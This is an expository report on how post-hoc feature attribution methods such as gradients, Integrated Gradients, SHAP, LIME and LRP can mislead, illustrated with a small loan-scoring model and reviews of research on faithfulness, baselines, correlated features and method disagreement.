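# Misleading explanations from post-hoc attribution methods: causes, conditions and detection

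## What a feature attribution says, and what makes one misleading

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that measures how much each input affected a single prediction. A bank might use one to show a rejected applicant which entries on the form mattered most. A radiologist might see one as a heatmap over an X-ray. Most modern models are too complicated to read directly, so researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such scores over the past decade or so. The scores often help, but they can also mislead. They may look convincing when the prediction depended on something else, or they may be correct by their own definition and still give the reader a false idea of the model.

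A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x), a number such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a cat. Each entry of x is a feature, such as an income, a word or the brightness of a pixel. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method computes after training, when f no longer changes. Feature attribution seems to be the most popular kind. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. As reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

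Feature attributions are attractive because they can reveal flaws that testing misses. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a data set in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate with the answer the model had to predict. A model trained on such data looks accurate in testing, because the test data contain the same correlation, but fails on new patients. This flaw is hard to spot from the predictions alone. An explanation that ranks the ID number near the top would expose it, provided the explanation correctly identifies what the model used.

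One small example will serve for all the methods. A bank scores applicants with

f = 3·income − 2·debt

and an applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 1, in whatever units the bank likes. The score is 4. To work out how much each feature counted, most methods need something to compare the applicant with, a baseline. Take a reference applicant with income 1 and debt 1, whose score is 1. The prediction exceeds the baseline's by 3, and the two applicants differ only in income.

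### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the model's output with respect to one feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this score with a linear image classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives, which together form the gradient. A saliency map shades each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative (in a colour image, the largest across the pixel's colour channels). Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

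The loan model's gradient is (3, −2) for every applicant. One more unit of income adds 3 to the score, and one more unit of debt subtracts 2. A saliency map would show the absolute values, 3 and 2.

A feature's gradient can be zero even when the feature affected the prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The gradient therefore violates what they call sensitivity, the requirement that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and receive different predictions, that feature should get a non-zero score.

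Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is evaluated moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The formula averages the slope for feature i along this line and multiplies it by the feature's total change. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. On the flat function above, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the feature gets 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In the loan model, income changed by 1 at a slope of 3, so it gets 3. Debt did not change, so it gets 0 whatever its slope.

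The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players. Start at the baseline, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far each switch moves the prediction. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ over all orders [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

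In this formula, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, for instance with the others set to their baseline values. The loan model's two features can be added in two orders. In both, income adds 3 and debt adds nothing, so income's average contribution is 3 and debt's is 0.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values. Calculating the values exactly requires going through all 2ᵈ subsets of d features, which is impractical beyond about 20 features. They also proved that, among explanations that consist of a constant plus one score per present feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the constant and the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall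 if a change to the model never shrinks that feature's contribution. The theorem assumes a definition of "absent", and different definitions yield different scores when features are correlated. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). If (1, 1) is the average applicant, the scores are again 3 for income and 0 for debt.

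Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same function and input. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change of 1 to it. Shapley values split the change equally between the two features, because raising either one alone leaves f at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

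LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a sealed box and imitates it near one input. It describes the input as a row of on/off switches: each word of a text is present or absent, each patch of an image visible or greyed out. It switches off random selections, runs the model on every altered copy, and then finds the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

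Here z is an altered copy and z′ is its row of switches. The weight π(z) shrinks with the copy's distance from the original, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features. The coefficients of g are the scores.

LIME's scores for the loan depend on how it alters the applicant's data. If it switches a feature off by setting it to its baseline value, the line 1 + 3·(income on) + 0·(debt on) fits the four possible copies exactly, and the scores are 3 and 0. If it instead nudges income and debt by random amounts and fits the line to the raw numbers, the scores are 3 and −2. A reader who knows only that LIME produced the chart cannot tell which pair to expect. Ribeiro and colleagues point out other limits: no set of image patches can explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, and there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model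 is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) opens the box and works backward through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the prediction itself as the total "relevance" of the output neuron. Each neuron k then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

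Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to k. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it arrives at the input. Treat the loan model as a network with one layer. Income contributes 6 and debt −2 to a total of 4, so those are their scores. The formula mentions no baseline, but there is one: Lundberg and Lee point out that LRP matches a related method, DeepLIFT, with every reference activation set to zero.

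Bach and colleagues also warn that a constant total guarantees very little. They describe a rule that divides the prediction in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. On the loan model, it would give income 4 × 6/8 = 3 and debt 4 × 2/8 = 1. The scores add up to 4 as required, but debt appears to count in the applicant's favour.

Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for convolutional networks, the standard design for images when Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed it. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map, averages it over all grid positions to get a weight αₖ, and draws

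ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The ReLU removes every region with a negative total. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that raise the score of the chosen class, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired object. The loan model has no feature maps, but a display that dropped negative scores would similarly show LRP's 6 for income and leave out debt.

| Method | Income | Debt | What the numbers measure |
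|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | Change in the score per unit of the feature |
| Saliency map | 3 | 2 | Size of that change, without its sign |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 0 | Share of the gap of 3 to the baseline |
| Shapley value | 3 | 0 | Share of the same gap, averaged over orders |
| LIME, features switched to baseline | 3 | 0 | Effect of each switch in a linear fit |
| LIME, features nudged | 3 | −2 | Slope of a linear fit near the applicant |
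| LRP | 6 | −2 | Share of the whole prediction of 4 |

Debt scores −2, 2 or 0 in the table, and every figure there is calculated correctly. The score of 0 means only that this applicant owes as much as the reference applicant. The model still uses debt, since f subtracts 2 for every unit of it. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that anyone who publishes scores should publish the assumptions with them. Showing that the scores add up to the correct total is not enough, because scores of 0 for income and 3 for debt would also add up to the gap of 3 and would be wrong.

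### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation that matches the model well is usually called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) separates the two completely, so an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. One way to get plausibility without faithfulness is to train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. The generator learns what good explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier did.

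Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of measuring how well people perform with an explanation, and they illustrate the problem with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights don't reflect how the model decided.

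Pinning down "true reasoning process" is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests rest on three assumptions, which the researchers often leave unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

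Each assumption can help show that an explanation is unfaithful, but none can prove that one is faithful across all inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think such proof is probably impossible, because an explanation simplifies the model, loses information, and so will depart from the model on some inputs. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can be high for one task or region of inputs and low for another. That seems the only workable reading, and it means that a claim that a method is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the model and the inputs.

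Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. In its strictest form it requires a constant L such that, for any two inputs,

‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where φ(x) is the list of scores for x. With the baseline at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients scores an applicant 3·(income − 1) and −2·(debt − 1), so L = 3 will do. Stability comes cheap, however. A method that printed the same list for every applicant to every bank would have L = 0 and would explain nothing. Nor is instability always the method's fault. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, note that some models change their behaviour abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and then a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too.

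All three properties are separate from the accuracy of the prediction, which depends on how well the model's output matches the world. If the loan applicant later defaults, the score of 4 was a poor forecast, but "income 3, debt 0" is as faithful as before. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that makes the same separation. Faithfulness concerns how the model decided, and a sound argument for the right answer may have no connection with that.

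### When an explanation misleads

An explanation is misleading if it leads a reasonable reader to a false belief about the model. A reasonable reader is someone who reads the scores with any accompanying labels and documentation and draws the ordinary conclusion.

An attribution can mislead in two ways. The score may be unfaithful to the model, like the one from the rule that counted debt in the applicant's favour. Or the score may be correct but the reader may misinterpret it, for example by taking "debt: 0" to mean that the model does not use debt. A better method fixes only the first problem, and a caption such as "compared with an applicant with income 1 and debt 1" fixes only the second.

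A drawback of this definition is that whether a chart is misleading depends on who reads it, so the same chart can mislead a customer and inform the engineer who built the model. Experiments are then needed to find out what readers conclude from such charts. But under a definition based only on the scores, "debt: 0" would count as harmless, and it plainly isn't. Four cases show what does and doesn't count as misleading under the definition used here.

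Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant who then defaults. An explanation of that approval is not misleading if what it conveys about the model is true. Faithful explanations of wrong predictions may even be the most useful kind. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who required explanations to make sense would have rejected this one. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise object to grading explanations against human-written answers, because such grading rewards an explanation for describing what the model should have done.

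**A right prediction with a plausible, unfaithful explanation.** Suppose the bank attaches a text generator trained on loan officers' notes, and it produces a sentence saying that the applicant's long employment supported the approval. The approval was right and the explanation is plausible, but f has no input for employment, so the explanation is false under any baseline. This is the clearest case of a misleading explanation and probably the most dangerous, because nothing prompts the reader to check. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

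**A correct score read as advice.** Paying off the loan would raise the applicant's score from 4 to 6, but the applicant sees "debt: 0" and concludes that it would not help. An applicant could make a similar mistake about income. With income 3 and debt 1, Integrated Gradients gives income a score of 6, yet one more unit of income would add only 3. Whether these explanations are misleading depends on how they are presented. If the bank prints the scores under the heading "How to improve your result", a reasonable reader will be misled and the bank is at fault. A reader who treats the scores as advice has only misread them if the bank states the comparison and adds that the scores do not predict the effect of changes.

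**Two models with the same predictions and different inner workings.** Engineers can rebuild the loan model without changing its function, so that one neuron first computes income + 10 and the output neuron then computes three times that, minus 2·debt, minus 30. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give both versions the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues require any attribution method to give identical attributions for two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, a property they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that comply and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that do not. Sarpong and Commey make the weaker claim that, for DeepLIFT and LRP, compliance depends on the propagation rule and the architecture. The rebuilt loan model shows how LRP can violate the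 requirement. The output neuron now receives 36 from the income side and −2 from debt. The LRP formula above, whose denominator leaves out constants such as the −30, splits the prediction of 4 in the ratio 36 to −2. Income gets about 4.24 and debt about −0.24, where they had 6 and −2 before.

Whether any of these lists is misleading depends on what the reader concludes about the model from it. Integrated Gradients scores support conclusions about how f's output depends on its inputs, and the two versions of the loan model are alike in that respect. The scores don't support conclusions about the steps between input and output. Assuming that equal predictions imply equal reasoning would remove this problem, but Jacovi and Goldberg only report that researchers rely on this assumption and leave its merits to later discussion.

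Agreement on every possible input is also a much stronger condition than agreement on the data at hand. Suppose that every applicant on file owes exactly one unit less than they earn, which makes the baseline (1, 1) an invented applicant. On those files, the model g = income + 2 gives the same scores as f. Integrated Gradients assigns income 1 and debt 0 for g, and income 3 and debt 0 for f. Debt gets 0 in both cases, even though f subtracts twice the debt and g does not use it. The gradients do differ, at (1, 0) for g and (3, −2) for f. Selvaraju and colleagues relied on a difference of this kind when they reported that Grad-CAM heatmaps helped untrained people identify the stronger of two image networks that had made identical predictions on the images shown. Networks of unequal strength must differ on other images, so the result does not conflict with implementation invariance.

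### A typology of failures

Bove and colleagues reviewed the literature on failed explanations and sorted the failures by origin. Some arise in the system (the model and the explanation method together) and others in the user. The loan examples in the last column were added for this report.

| Failure | Origin | What happens | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | System | The prediction is wrong or the explanation unfaithful | An approved applicant defaults |
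| Competing | System | Parts of one explanation conflict | Income and debt rise together in the data, yet their scores have opposite signs |
| Unstable | System | Similar cases get dissimilar explanations | Two near-identical applicants see different features at the top |
| Incompatible | System | Two methods disagree on one prediction | Debt scores 0 with one method and −2 with another |
| Mismatch | User | The format does not suit the user's need | The applicant wanted to know what to change and got a list of scores |
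| Counterintuitive | User | The content contradicts what an expert knows | A loan officer cannot believe that debt scored 0 |
| Biased inference | User | A cognitive bias distorts a sound explanation | The applicant forms a view from the first feature on the list |

Their use of "misleading" is wider than the definition above because it includes faithful explanations of wrong predictions, which they argue can make an error look respectable. That risk is real, but the resulting false belief is about the applicant, not the model. Their use is also narrower because it excludes cases where a reader mistakes a correct score for a measure of something else, which would fall under mismatch or biased inference.

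A more serious difference concerns gradient-based methods. Bove and colleagues count these methods as working by design and their explanations as faithful, because a formula defines the methods outright. They look for any problems with them under the other headings. By that standard, the score of zero on the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues is faithful, even though it belongs to the only feature the model has. The term "faithful" is more useful if it means that an explanation reports what the model relied on, which a correctly computed formula may not do.

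The typology is stronger on how failures combine. Instability may come from random sampling inside the explanation method, from a model that really is erratic, or from a user who considers two cases similar when the model treats them differently. The remedies differ. Bove and colleagues cite attempts to retrain a model to make its explanations more stable, but this changes the model one set out to understand. They advise developers to check faithfulness first because the task is purely technical and needs no users. Since the typology comes from a reading of the literature, it does not show how often each failure occurs.

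Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that the field is equipped for that check. They argue that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is and that there is no formal standard even for attributions. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, so most of the papers that tested faithfulness had no formal definition of their goal. The percentages are approximate, because manual checks agreed with the language model on 22 of 25 answers, but errors at that rate are too few to explain the gap. The available tests also measure different things, and one method can pass some of them and fail others.

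An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help its user. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a faithful heatmap that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the heatmap adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. They argue that in most cases an explanation must be faithful and also meet the other needs of its purpose. They make an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

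Practitioners are even less rigorous. Of the 34 respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like these tools. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was comparing the explanation with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the employment sentence from the bank's text generator would have a good chance of passing.

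## The comparison an attribution depends on

In the loan example, the applicant's debt scored 0 only because the reference applicant owed the same amount. Integrated Gradients would have scored debt +4 if the reference applicant had owed 3, and −2 if the reference applicant had owed nothing. The model and the applicant are the same in all three cases. An attribution explains why the model made this prediction rather than some other one, so readers need to know what the comparison was to interpret the scores.

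Sarpong and Commey note that users rarely see the choices that define this comparison. They count five, of which each method involves only some.

| Choice | Question it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does the model return when a feature is absent? | SHAP and other Shapley methods |
| Reference, or baseline | Compared with which input? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
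| Path | By which route from the baseline to the input? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as nearby? | LIME, covering up parts of an image |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ when the baseline is (0, 0). With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If x₁ rises first on a path from (0, 0), the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit, and reversing the order gives all the credit to x₁. The scores add up to 1 in all four cases, even though they divide the credit differently.

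### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) climbs steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1. At x = 1 the output is 0.993, but the gradient is only 5e^(−5), about 0.034. As with the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient misses a feature that produced the whole output, a problem called saturation. Integrated Gradients again recovers the difference:

(1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ 5e^(−5α) dα = 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.993

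Sarpong and Commey present this as the repair for saturation, and it works for a reader who wants to know how much the feature has contributed since x = 0. For a reader who wants to know what a small increase in x would do, the gradient of 0.034 is more useful. The repair also depends on the baseline. From x = 0.5, Integrated Gradients returns only 0.075, because most of the function's rise occurs before that point. LIME's result depends on how widely it spreads its altered copies. If they all lie very close to x = 1, the fitted slope is about 0.034, but if they are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and weighted equally, it is about 0.24. All of these figures are correct, and they differ because they are based on different comparisons.

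With images, the usual baseline of zeros is a black picture. A black pixel matches it and so scores 0, even if the classifier recognised the object by its blackness. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. But the average of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey, and with that baseline the grey pixels score 0 instead. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues showing that the two baselines can produce opposite signs for most features. Averaging the scores over many baselines from the training data prevents any one colour from automatically scoring 0, but makes the comparison harder to describe.

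### Correlated features

Suppose a model f = x₁ returns its first feature and ignores its second, x₂, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Each feature is 1 or −1 equally often, so its mean is 0, and both are 1 for the input being explained. Computing Shapley values requires the model's output when only some features are known, which is commonly defined in two ways. The conditional definition averages f over the cases in the data that match the known features. The interventional definition keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others independently of them.

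| Features known | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional definition, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½, even though the model never reads x₂. Under the interventional definition, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, as one would hope. But the 0 in the third row is the average of f(1, 1) and f(−1, 1), and the input (−1, 1) never occurs. This is harmless here because the formula for f is known everywhere, but a trained model could return anything for such an input.

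Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue for the interventional definition. Shapley values are supposed to be zero for a player who contributes nothing. They explain that x₂ gets a nonzero value here because the conditional game includes the data's correlations, so x₂ contributes to the game even though it doesn't contribute to f. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so to find out what an input did, one should set it directly without changing the others.

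On this view, Lundberg and Lee treated the correct definition as an approximation. They defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones only because conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. They also note that SHAP's tool for tree models had meanwhile switched to the interventional definition. Such an update can change a model's explanations even when the model stays the same.

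Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional values a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Interventional values depend on how the model extrapolates. If a data set has a column x₃ that is the product of x₁ and x₂, filling in x₃ independently produces rows that break this rule, and the model's predictions for those rows become part of the explanation. Conditional values require a model of how every subset of features relates to the rest, and they also depend on which columns are listed. For example, if f = A·B, where A and B are independent, average 0 and both equal 1 for this input, each gets a score of ½. Adding a column C that exactly copies B leaves the predictions unchanged but raises A's score to ⅔ and gives B and C ⅙ each. If B were a protected attribute such as sex and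 C a seemingly neutral proxy, a fairness audit that included C would report different scores from one that left it out, even though the function is effectively the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that interventional values suit questions about the model, conditional values suit questions about the world, and most uses of explanations concern the model. They tested both the interventional and the conditional case.

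For the first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This result was close to inevitable because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is exactly the change produced by resetting that feature to its average.

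The second test is more informative. It used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the 1,000 genes plus noise. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values spread the credit back over the group, and they ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top. However, the elastic net, another linear model, already spreads its weights over correlated genes, so switching to it may bring some of the same improvement.

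Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict five-year mortality from four measurements that did not include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional values gave it credit and interventional values did not. They suggest using this to detect bias, since a model may rely on features correlated with a protected attribute even when that attribute is not an input. That use is reasonable, but a reader who takes the conditional values as a list of the model's inputs will wrongly conclude that body mass index is one of them.

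*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third definition, based on what would happen in the world if someone set a feature by hand. Its scores match the interventional ones if two features correlate because of a common cause, and the conditional ones if they correlate because they influence each other, so the user has to know which explains the correlation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of definition controversial and reports results for both of the older definitions.

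### Other objections to Shapley values

When features are independent, the conditional and interventional definitions coincide, but Kumar and colleagues raise objections that apply even then. If a model multiplies independent features that average 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores ½. The scores don't reflect that one more unit of x₂ would add 10 to the output, while one more unit of x₁ would add only 0.1. Kumar and colleagues also question explaining a prediction by its difference from the average prediction, because there may be no input that produces the average. For example, a model that outputs only 0 or 1 can have an average prediction of 0.4.

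One could reply that ½ each is a fair division of an output the features produced jointly. When either feature is at its average value, the product is 0, so neither can change the output unless the other also differs from its average. Sarpong and Commey interpret equal scores of this kind as an evenly split interaction and describe methods that score pairs of features directly. Such a method would assign the whole 1 to the pair, which a list with one score per feature cannot show.

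Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Their paper *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exactly computed Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of 0 and an irrelevant one a non-zero score, even for the same prediction. Another of their papers, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for Boolean functions of any number of variables.

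A small invented model, with numbers as outputs, shows how a relevant feature can score 0. All four inputs are equally likely.

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 5 |

At the input (1, 1) the prediction is 1, against an average of 2. Neither feature alone guarantees a prediction of 1, so both are relevant. Fixing x₁ first lowers the expected output from 2 to 1.5, but fixing it after x₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. These two contributions cancel, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores −1.

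*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the concept is fundamentally flawed, and suggests that the calculation includes sets of features that should not count. The obvious defence is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, but in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they cannot imagine a meaning for the scores that would not mislead people in such cases. The small model does suggest a meaning for the 0, which is that x₁'s effect on the expected output averages to zero over both orders. This is coherent, but few readers would think of it when they see a 0. The objection therefore shows that "importance" is a poor label for the scores, but it does not refute the mathematics. Huang and Marques-Silva leave open how common such functions are, so it is hard to say how much this matters for trained models.

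### The disagreement problem

Methods that make different comparisons should often give conflicting results, and practitioners report that they do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists from US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most minded when the methods named different top features (21 people), gave them different signs (19) or put them in a different order (18). Hardly anyone minded differences in the raw numbers, since 24 of the 25 thought those were not comparable.

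The researchers turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works with any model), the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used two tables of data about people, a collection of news texts, and a set of photographs.

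- **Tables.** One data set covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each and a risk label from an algorithm called COMPAS. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings on multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit data set with 20 features.
- **Texts.** Among the top 11 words, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten at the same rank.
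- **Photographs.** LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001.

Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used far more than the recommended number, and on the COMPAS data KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of the seven features. The pattern of agreement suggests that the methods disagree because they make different comparisons. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes at or near the input, while the other two multiply slopes by the input's distance from a baseline or from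 zero.

In a separate study, 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, said what they would do when two explanations conflicted. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, and 68% of the answers were that the two mostly or completely disagreed. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was one of the two methods, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Most of their reasons did not depend on what the network did. About a third concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were the tools for tabular data.

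Of the 14 people who had encountered disagreement in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners resolve conflicts arbitrarily or not at all is based on 12 of these 14 people.

Later work finds the same thing with other methods. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), Somani and Prasad applied nine methods to one image classifier. On a standard set of photographs, the regions that Grad-CAM and LIME highlighted often overlapped by less than 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. Somani and Prasad also scored each heatmap against the object's outline, which suits their purpose of cutting objects out of pictures but does not test faithfulness.

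Scores can also conflict when the method stays the same and the model changes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models with matching predictions on 24 data sets. Attributions agreed well between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but much less between a tree-based and a linear model. The likely cause is that the models differed on inputs outside the data, as the loan models f and g did despite agreeing on every applicant on file.

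### Is disagreement a failure?

Sarpong and Commey think disagreement between attribution methods usually isn't a fault. They argue that it is evidence about the model only to the extent that both methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution, and that otherwise it reflects differences in those choices. They also consider dependence on the baseline correct behaviour, which becomes a fault only if researchers hide the baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. They cite an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as evidence that some disagreement is unavoidable.

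Two attribution methods can even give a feature opposite signs without either being wrong. Kumar and colleagues discuss the function f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average output is 0. At x = 1.5 the output is 1.75, so the Shapley value is +1.75, but the gradient is −1. The Shapley value is positive because the feature raises the prediction above the average, while the gradient is negative because increasing x further would lower the prediction.

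The case for calling disagreement a failure depends on how people read the scores. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial, and who was willing to trust the model because of the first. Even if every number is right, two such explanations can mislead a user, because both appear to show which features mattered and nothing indicates that they answer different questions.

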